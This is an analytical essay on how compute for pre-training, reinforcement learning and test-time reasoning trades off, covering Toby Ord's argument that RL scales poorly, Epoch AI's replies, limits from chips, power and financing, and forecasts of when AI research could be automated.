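Developers can also use test-time compute to train models. When a model finds a good answer after long reasoning or many attempts, the developer can train the next model to produce it directly, a process called distillation. AlphaZero is built on this idea. In Jones's experiments, each network played games with the help of search, which improved its moves, and then learned from those games. The improved network made the next search stronger. Starting from random play, the networks reached almost perfect play on a 9×9 board in about three hours on a single chip.

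RL on language models does something similar in small steps, using groups of rollouts instead of the search. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore distinguishes inference compute that improves answers for outside users from inference compute that a lab uses in training.

A developer can quickly recover the compute used to generate training solutions. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, and the developer trains it on one correct solution to each. If the model can then solve similar problems on the first attempt, it saves 63 attempts per question, and the developer recovers the compute after a little over a million questions. If it still needs 32 attempts, the developer recovers the compute after about two million. Even a small saving per question is worthwhile for a popular service, as long as the improvement carries over to new questions.

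How much carries over is harder to establish. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 66 on the 2025 AIME after fine-tuning, mostly on chains of thought from other organisations' models, and its final score was 78. But Olmo's compute total doesn't include the compute that went into those other models.

Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers rather than to imitate finished ones. They sampled 64 answers per question and built training examples in which up to four wrong answers led to a correct one. The model's answers improved with each revision, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But it also revised about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the team still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its answers.

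Prices provide broader but less precise evidence. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, while MIRI's median estimate for a different set of tests is 73 times. Distillation contributed to these falls, but so did better pre-training, more efficient software and cheaper chips, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI also says that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the true saving on everyday work may be smaller.

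Distillation can't teach a model answers that the search never found, so on Snell and colleagues' hardest questions there would have been almost nothing to learn from. It also can't remove the steps that a task requires. A model may learn to find a mathematical argument without trying ten others first, but an agent repairing a large program still has to read the files, run the tests and wait for the results.

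## Whether reinforcement learning gives poorer returns than the other two

Most estimates of how training compute trades against test-time compute either predate large-scale RL or count it together with pre-training. Ord tried to estimate this trade-off for RL alone in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) and concluded that RL gives very poor returns. He argued that RL had looked like an efficient use of compute only because developers started with so little of it, and that this advantage was nearly gone.

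### From two charts to a factor of a million

The argument starts with two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both plot o1's pass@1 on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. Increasing test-time compute by a factor of about 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute by the same factor raised it from about 33% to 66%.

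Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points at test time and 16.5 points in RL. At the RL rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord puts the slope of the RL line at almost exactly half that of the test-time line, which gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3 gives a similar figure. As RL compute grew about 10,000-fold, first in o1 and then in o3, the score on another version of the AIME rose from 26% to 88%. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes about 7,400 times the compute.

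On these numbers, ten times as much RL is worth about three times as much test-time compute. Ord found the same ratio between finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on a software test and a science test.

Ord's last step is to compare RL with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. From work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord infers that matching such a jump at test time requires about 1,000 times the compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, it needs six, or a million times the compute. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a million times as much compute would take 200 billion of them.

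### When more RL stops being cheap

While RL is a tiny part of training, a developer can increase it tenfold and barely raise the total compute. The table counts pre-training as 1 unit of compute.

| RL before | RL after | Total training before | Total training after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
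| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI would have used 9% more training compute to get a gain that otherwise takes three times as many tokens in every answer. But an xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 already took as much compute as pre-training, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL compute, after which scaling RL would add heavily to total training compute. In the November 2025 revision of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a second jump if developers increased RL compute a hundredfold.

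More RL can still save compute overall for a popular model, because training happens once, while longer answers take extra compute every time. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds 9 times the pre-training compute. Getting the same improvement by generating three times as many tokens adds twice the compute already used to answer users. RL therefore uses less compute if answering users takes more than 4.5 times the pre-training compute over the model's life. For the next tenfold increase in RL, that threshold rises to 45 times.

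This calculation treats RL as a way to save tokens, but much of its effect has been to make longer reasoning useful. Ord had earlier compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. He assumed that Anthropic had built both on the same base model, which their identical pre-training loss also suggests. He first estimated how well the reasoning model would do with as few tokens as its predecessor, then how much it gained by using more, up to about 30 times as many.

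| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Most of the improvement therefore requires the model to generate extra tokens for every question. RL still matters because it trained the model to use those tokens well.

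### What a pass or fail can teach

Ord's proposed cause is that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. He set this out in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which measures the information in bits. One bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail reveals on average

bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

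The pass/fail result of a rollout gives an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, which is the maximum. At a success rate of 1%, the average is only 0.08 bits. A success then gives 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected, but only about one rollout in a hundred succeeds, and each failure gives almost no information.

In pre-training, every token gives the model some information. With the roughly 100,000 tokens GPT-4 can use, each one provides about 16 bits if the model knows nothing. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can already predict a good deal.

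| Training signal | Bits | Tokens | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | about 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Short rollout, 50% success | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Short rollout, 1% success | 0.08 | 10,000 | 0.000008 |
| Long rollout, 50% success | 1 | 1 million | 0.000001 |

By this count, pre-training gives 30,000 times as much information per token as short rollouts at their most informative, and 3 million times as much as long ones.

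These are upper limits, and the one for pre-training is especially loose. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to 2.85 bits per token, but by the corrected formula even a perfect predictor would be left with 2.62 bits, so only about 0.23 bits reflected anything Chinchilla could still have learned. The Oxford AIGI essay adds that a grader that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit, and that information differs in value, since it nearly always matters whether an attempt worked, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever does.

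This explanation also does not by itself account for RL's gentler slope in the charts, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of *How well does RL scale*. If RL needed 30,000 times as much compute as pre-training for every gain, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic axis but rise just as steeply. The slope would be gentler only if the information per FLOP fell as training proceeded.

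Rollouts that get longer during training would have that effect. Ord replied that DeepSeek-R1's average rollout grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The reader agreed, but guessed that RL needs only 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, not the three times that Ord's estimate implies. Matching 100 times the pre-training compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much. A developer could also limit the problem by keeping rollouts from growing, though that is harder on long tasks.

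### How much the charts can support

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original o1 charts, and Epoch AI raised this as an objection in its February 2026 reply to Ord. The objection is now somewhat weaker, because Ord's November version reproduces a later copy from OpenAI that marks relative amounts, and both axes cover a factor of 100. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also gives good reasons to think that the training axis on the o3 chart shows RL compute alone. If it showed total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pre-training.

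The absolute amounts and GPT-5's RL budget remain unknown. Ord noted that GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens and that this would fit a tenfold increase in RL. OpenAI has not confirmed such an increase, so the comparison can't test the rule. GPT-5 may also have benefited from better training tasks or penalties on long answers.

The result is much the same in odds as in percentages, which flatten as they approach 100% and so could distort a comparison of slopes. With 100 times the test-time compute, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1:4 to 4:1, so each tenfold increase multiplied them by four. With 100 times the RL compute, they rose from about 1:2 to 2:1, so each tenfold increase multiplied them by two. Matching the sixteenfold improvement from test-time compute would take four doublings, which again requires 10,000 times the RL compute.

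It matters much more that the ratio comes from one type of test and one way of using test-time compute. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring program chose among 1,000. Going from one attempt to 1,000 multiplied the odds by less than five, or by about 1.7 for each tenfold increase. RL doubled them, so it had the better return on the model from which Ord derived his rule when the alternative was more attempts instead of longer reasoning. Newer models have also shown smaller gains. In the AI Security Institute's experiments with six of them, ten times the tokens added between 0.1 and 12 points depending on the test, far less than 30. Ord acknowledges that test-time scaling sometimes levels off or rises more slowly, but he found the steep slope on several reasoning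 tests, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

The factor of a million is much less well supported than the factor of 10,000. At the exchange rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times the training compute replaces about 225 times the test-time compute, and squaring that gives a factor of about 50,000 for reinforcement learning. Ord's earlier rule of thumb, that ten times the test-time compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, gives a factor from 10,000 to about 240 million.

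Jones's networks are also an odd choice of evidence for the value of pre-training, because they learned entirely by RL. His results suggest that RL can scale very well when the training signal is rich. AlphaZero's networks learn from the moves a search prefers in each position, as well as from who won, whereas a language model may get only a single pass-or-fail result after a million tokens.

### Falling prices and better recipes

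Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that when a model can solve a task with more test-time compute, adding that compute is often cheaper than doing more RL. It adds that the gap may be wider than he estimated, because he mostly left out repeated attempts. It also accepts that harder tasks tend to need more steps, so users will pay for many tokens. But it disputes how long this cost will remain a burden and how poor the returns to RL are.

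Its first point is that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI model able to do it, a tenfold fall each year would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Part of the fall comes from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

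This answers part of a worry that Ord raised in the discussion of *How well does RL scale*. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI. If the equivalent of a new GPT generation takes 1,000 times the test-time compute, they would have to pay about $1,000 a day, and Ord doubts that most consumers will soon pay more than $10. At Epoch AI's rate, falling prices would cancel a thousandfold increase in three to just over four years. At the rate Ord assumed, efficiency gains of about threefold a year, it would take about six. The extra cost of any particular ability is therefore temporary at either rate, though someone who always wants the newest model would still face it.

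Epoch AI also argues that RL has become more efficient since o1 and o3. It points to a study in which a newer recipe had more than twice GRPO's slope. Doubling RL's slope on the o1 chart would make it equal to that of test-time compute and reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100. The study used far less compute than OpenAI did, so this is only an indication of how much the method matters. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it took up so little of the budget, and much of the later effort went into new subjects instead of higher scores in mathematics.

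The third point means that no exchange rate between RL and test-time compute can cover every task. RL has made some tasks possible that an earlier model could not do with any amount of test-time compute, including many of METR's test tasks. One of Ord's commenters asked whether xAI could match Grok 4 by giving the pre-RL model 100 times the test-time compute. Ord didn't claim that it could, but replied that RL and longer reasoning work together, so RL doesn't avoid rising costs per use.

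### The forecast against the record of 2026

One premise of Ord's argument was that scaling up pre-training had stalled. This was true at OpenAI when he wrote, since pre-training there began to improve again only with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz. The stall was less complete at Anthropic, where loss fell by about 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to 机器之心. So within months of Ord's essay, better base models had again become a major source of progress.

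But the premise was about compute, where it has held up better. Most Claude models released in 2026 took no more than about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, whereas each new GPT generation used to take a hundred times as much as the last. Pre-training recovered mainly through better algorithms and data. Ord had said in the online discussion that his main claim was that compute was becoming a weaker driver of AI progress. He also expected overall progress to slow, but called this secondary.

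RL also kept improving models. Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index include pairs of models with almost the same pre-training loss. Most of the difference in score within each pair should therefore come from later training and longer reasoning.

| Models | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 to 0.279 | 130 to 140.5 |
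| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.250 to 0.248 | 169.9 to 174.6 |
| Internal model of August 2026 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.238 to 0.237 | 175.8 to 179.4 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out two months apart, in June and August 2026, so models were still improving quickly after pre-training. Kaplan and his company act as if they expect further gains. According to 机器之心, he warns that a limit on pre-training loss would push laboratories towards smaller base models with very intensive RL, which would be pointless if RL had stopped producing gains.

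Open models allow a rougher estimate of how much progress comes from outside pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted their capability scores to the base model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov measured loss on code, and recent training puts more emphasis on code, which could have distorted the estimate. This seems less likely because the result hardly changed when he used web pages instead. He is unsure whether the estimate carries over to the leading companies'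 closed models.

OpenAI's scores fit Ord's view somewhat better. Its models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while pre-training loss did not change. They then gained more slowly, 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though loss fell sharply in the second half of that period. One would expect this slowdown if the first rounds of RL and long reasoning brought a large gain that developers couldn't repeat as cheaply. But points may also be harder to gain near the top of the index, so the slowdown isn't proof.

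Ord was broadly right about cost. RL now appears to take more than half of training compute for some models, so another tenfold increase in RL would make them more than five times as expensive to train.

None of these figures separates the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. A model released in 2026 typically had more RL than its predecessor, was trained on better tasks and can work for longer, so comparing models by release date mixes the three effects. Separating them would require training one base model with RL, saving copies at several points, and testing every copy at the same token budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily run such a test, but neither has published one.

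## How much further each kind of compute can grow

Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer can't increase RL compute tenfold without a far larger total compute budget. These budgets have kept growing so far. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so the compute used in the largest known run grew about fourfold a year over that period.

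If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest training run would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may have trained models that large without disclosing it, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Final training runs may therefore have stopped following the trend, even though companies' total compute has kept growing.

### Chips, power and money

Pre-training, RL and test-time compute all need the same chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its growth will eventually slow to 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at their current rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, as the bottlenecks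 in 2025.

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what the state of New York uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The research firm Gartner warned in June that access to power could become the limit on growth by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*).

Money looked like less of a problem until recently. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for the chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of that. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5%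 on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment.

In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The main reasons were slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies and tighter financing, especially for projects without the backing of a large cloud company. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, were a smaller factor.

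*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes more of the forecast's revision to falling prices than to falling volumes, so the cut in computing power is smaller than the cut in dollars. The new forecast has spending rise only 14% a year, from $627 billion in 2027 to $923 billion in 2030. If a dollar keeps buying 1.35 times as much computing power each year, as it has in the past, the computing power sold each year would grow about 1.5-fold annually. Faster price cuts would raise that figure.

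### The leading developers' share

A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as the company can keep taking a larger share of them. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You examines how long this can last. He estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 (an H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power). The table combines that total with later estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI in the table is the former xAI.

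| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38%. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and other uses such as the recommendation systems behind social media feeds.

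OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Josh You supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the world total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If all five developers quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would reach the limit sooner, needing every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need every chip by early 2028.

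After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even allowing for better chips. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, spending would have to triple. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029, about 8% of today's world output. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speedup, he doesn't expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

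### Run length, task length and waiting time

Pre-training has a limit of its own in the length of a run. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, but has less time before the planned release. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of T years that ends on a fixed date then delivers effective compute in proportion to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best run length is 8.6 months. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach that length around May 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

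Longer training runs would add little. If today's largest runs take three and a half months, extending them to the best length, 8.6 months, would raise effective compute by only about a third. Faster algorithmic progress would make the best length shorter.

RL is limited by the supply of good tasks and by how long they take. Under Microsoft AI's limit on the age of rollouts, 10,000 learning steps take at least 16 days when the median rollout lasts 93 minutes. The minimum would rise to 250 days if the median rollout lasted a day, which is about as long as the longest sensible pre-training run, and to nearly five years if it lasted a week. With rollouts that long, developers would have to learn more from each step, accept older rollouts, or train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over.

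Test-time compute depends on what users will pay and how long they will wait. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve grows 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Higher prices or usage limits have to close the gap, and hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Better hardware and software for long tasks help somewhat. By Epoch AI's count, capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

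Waiting time is harder to reduce. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs almost three hours to write a million tokens and nearly four months to write a billion. Models also take time to read long texts before they start writing. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the delay before GPT-5.6's first token grew with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text would mean about a hundred times the wait. For Claude 5 models, the delay grew almost in proportion to length.

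### Experiments and final runs

A company uses much more compute for research than for training its finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the two at three companies.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Approximate cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
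| MiniMax, Q4 2024–Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the FLOP each model took, the likely efficiency of the chips and typical rental prices. The error margins are wide. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost, and without it final runs fall to 12.2% of the company's spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

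The rest of the money pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. MiniMax spends a smaller share on these than OpenAI does, as might be expected if companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

Experiments compete for compute with all three kinds of scaling. Developers have to test pre-training ideas on fairly large models, as Magic's experience showed, and RL recipes in long runs, because a recipe that does better early on may not stay ahead. To find out whether an agent makes good use of 50 million tokens, they have to let it use that many on each of many tasks. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI scaled up post-training for GPT-5 as far as it could in 2025, and that going further would have required more data, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run.

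A company could still move compute from experiments to final runs. Raising the final runs' share of its compute from 10% to 20% would double their compute and cut everything else by only a ninth. But that gain happens once, whereas if algorithms improve threefold a year, experiments provide the equivalent of another doubling about every eight months, for as long as researchers keep finding improvements. This helps explain why final runs are so much smaller than the hardware allows. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the largest site's capacity at over 20 such runs a month. In nine months, that site could have trained a model with about seven times Grok 4's compute.

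### Another hundredfold

If compute grows by a factor r each year, another hundredfold increase, like those between the early GPT generations, takes

years = log 100 / log r

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | Years | Reached, starting from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training compute since 2020 | 2.9 | Late 2029 |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | 3.3 | Spring 2030 |
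| 2.5-fold | Chip production since 2024 | 5.0 | End of 2031 |
| 1.5-fold | SemiAnalysis's spending forecast after 2027 | 11.4 | 2038 |

Growth may well slow partway. If it slowed at the end of 2028 from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip production is growing, a hundredfold increase would take four years (two years of each, or 16 × 6.25), only about eight months longer than without the slowdown. Slowing to 1.5-fold instead would add about three years. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You calls a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, since it requires tenfold annual growth, and says one every three years might be feasible.

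The same calculation applies to RL and test-time compute if their shares of the total stay fixed. Either can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the total.

### How forecasts use these rates

Slower compute growth can delay AI progress twice, once through smaller models and again through fewer experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this idea. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments, and experiments are limited only by compute. The growth rate of a model's time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute:

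horizon growth = e × (1 + q) × compute growth

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and q is the percentage by which algorithms improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%. Growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, horizon growth falls by a third, so a doubling time of 7 months lengthens to about 10.6 months. Using OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the team forecast that models would reach 50% reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Horizons have recently been doubling faster than every 7 months, so these dates are probably too late, but the delays show how much can depend on compute.

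Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also lets labour improve algorithms:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))ᵃ × Cᶻ × S¹⁻ᵇ

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. This fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. When AI does half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling the number of people. A larger b means further improvements get harder to find.

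Kwa assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. With middle values for his other assumptions, AI did 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and effective compute must grow about two-million-fold before AI does 99% of them.

| Compute growth | Effective compute growth, with software at 5-fold | Date of 99% automation |
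|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20-fold | Late 2030 |
| 2.6-fold | 13-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| None | 5-fold | Early 2035 |

These dates assume that both rates stay constant. In the full model, compute growth slows after 2029 while automation speeds up research, and the median date is 2032. The last row understates how much a freeze in compute would slow progress, because software progress in the equation also depends on compute. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

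The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when AI will reach an earlier and easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median forecasts of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. The mid-2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

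That update relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that it is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This shortcut assumes that whatever drives the trend continues. The group's full model instead uses effective compute, which depends on explicit paths for compute, human labour and automated research. Two other ways of setting the threshold, from time horizons and from revenue, gave similar dates. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

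The group had not updated its compute inputs since December 2025, and its member Brendan Halstead thought by mid-2026 that they were too low. SemiAnalysis's November revision suggests they may instead be too high for the years after 2027. Lowering them for those years would hardly change Kokotajlo's date, which depends mostly on chips that companies will install before then. Lifland's and Kwa's dates are more sensitive to the later years. Kwa expects AI systems to outperform human AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows development or progress hits a wall. The wall he has in mind is something like a slowdown in compute and human labour around 2030, with no architectural breakthroughs and no new way for laboratories to turn spending into better performance.

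## The dispute over whether scaling existing methods will suffice

Forecasts like Kwa's and the AI Futures Project's assume that enough effective compute will eventually automate AI research. Many researchers doubt this, or doubt that the resulting AI would match people at everything. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, because they have different goals in mind and define "existing method" differently.

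### What the methods are supposed to be enough for

The weakest claim is that existing methods will produce agents useful enough to change the economy. A stronger claim is that they will automate AI research. The strongest is that they will match people at everything, including physical work and jobs that newcomers have to learn from scratch.

The claims are connected because AI systems that could do AI research might discover what the existing methods lack. Someone can therefore believe that today's methods are missing something fundamental and still expect them to lead indirectly to AI that matches people at everything.

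Strictly, scaling existing methods means using the same recipe with more compute. Hardly anyone defends that version, and developers also change their recipes. Magic, for example, needed tens of changes to match DeepSeek with a fiftieth of the compute. The dispute is about a looser version, in which developers keep improving pre-training, RL and long reasoning. The looser version is much more plausible but also harder to refute, because its supporters can count almost any new idea as an improvement to an old method.

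### The case that they are enough

Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same thing. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. OpenAI's test code would take about 1.30 bits per token with GPT-4o's base model and 1.10 with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Once a model has exploited easy patterns such as spelling and grammar, further savings increasingly require understanding. For example, working out what a program does helps a model predict what the program will print.

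The chess experiments support Pachocki's view that RL mostly harnesses what prediction has already produced, since pre-training loss predicted the models' ranking after RL almost perfectly. But Ivanov found that about half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than lower loss. Pachocki's argument is also about where today's abilities come from, so it doesn't by itself show that better prediction will supply the ones still missing.

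In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. In an earlier essay he described this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, through a computer and without needing a body.

Amodei describes the scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive ability as compute grows. But a fitted law such as Chinchilla predicts only loss, with diminishing returns. Exponential progress therefore has to come from fast growth in compute, better recipes or automated research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) emphasised automated research, writing in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own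 successors. Such progress no longer depends on compute alone, since automated researchers can also improve the methods.

Magic makes a narrower claim, that pre-training, RL on agent tasks and long context are "sufficient to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI R ...". Long context means the model can read a lot of text at once, such as a whole codebase and the records of past experiments. So far, Magic has published results on its new recipe only for pre-training. They show that a small company can catch up at predicting code, which falls far short of running a research programme.

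Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes the strongest claim for existing methods. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that no further breakthroughs are needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

### Evidence from AI research itself

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from it that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and he now expects full automation sooner than he did before.

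A doubling in the speed of research also limits the share of research time that can depend on waiting for compute. If a share w of the time goes to experiments that AI can't make faster, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/w. A twofold speed-up means that w is at most 50%. If w is 50%, progress has already reached its maximum speed, but if w is 10%, it could become five times as fast as it is now. Davidson therefore thinks the evidence rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, but not a milder one in which compute becomes the constraint later. Many improvements might also appear only in larger training runs.

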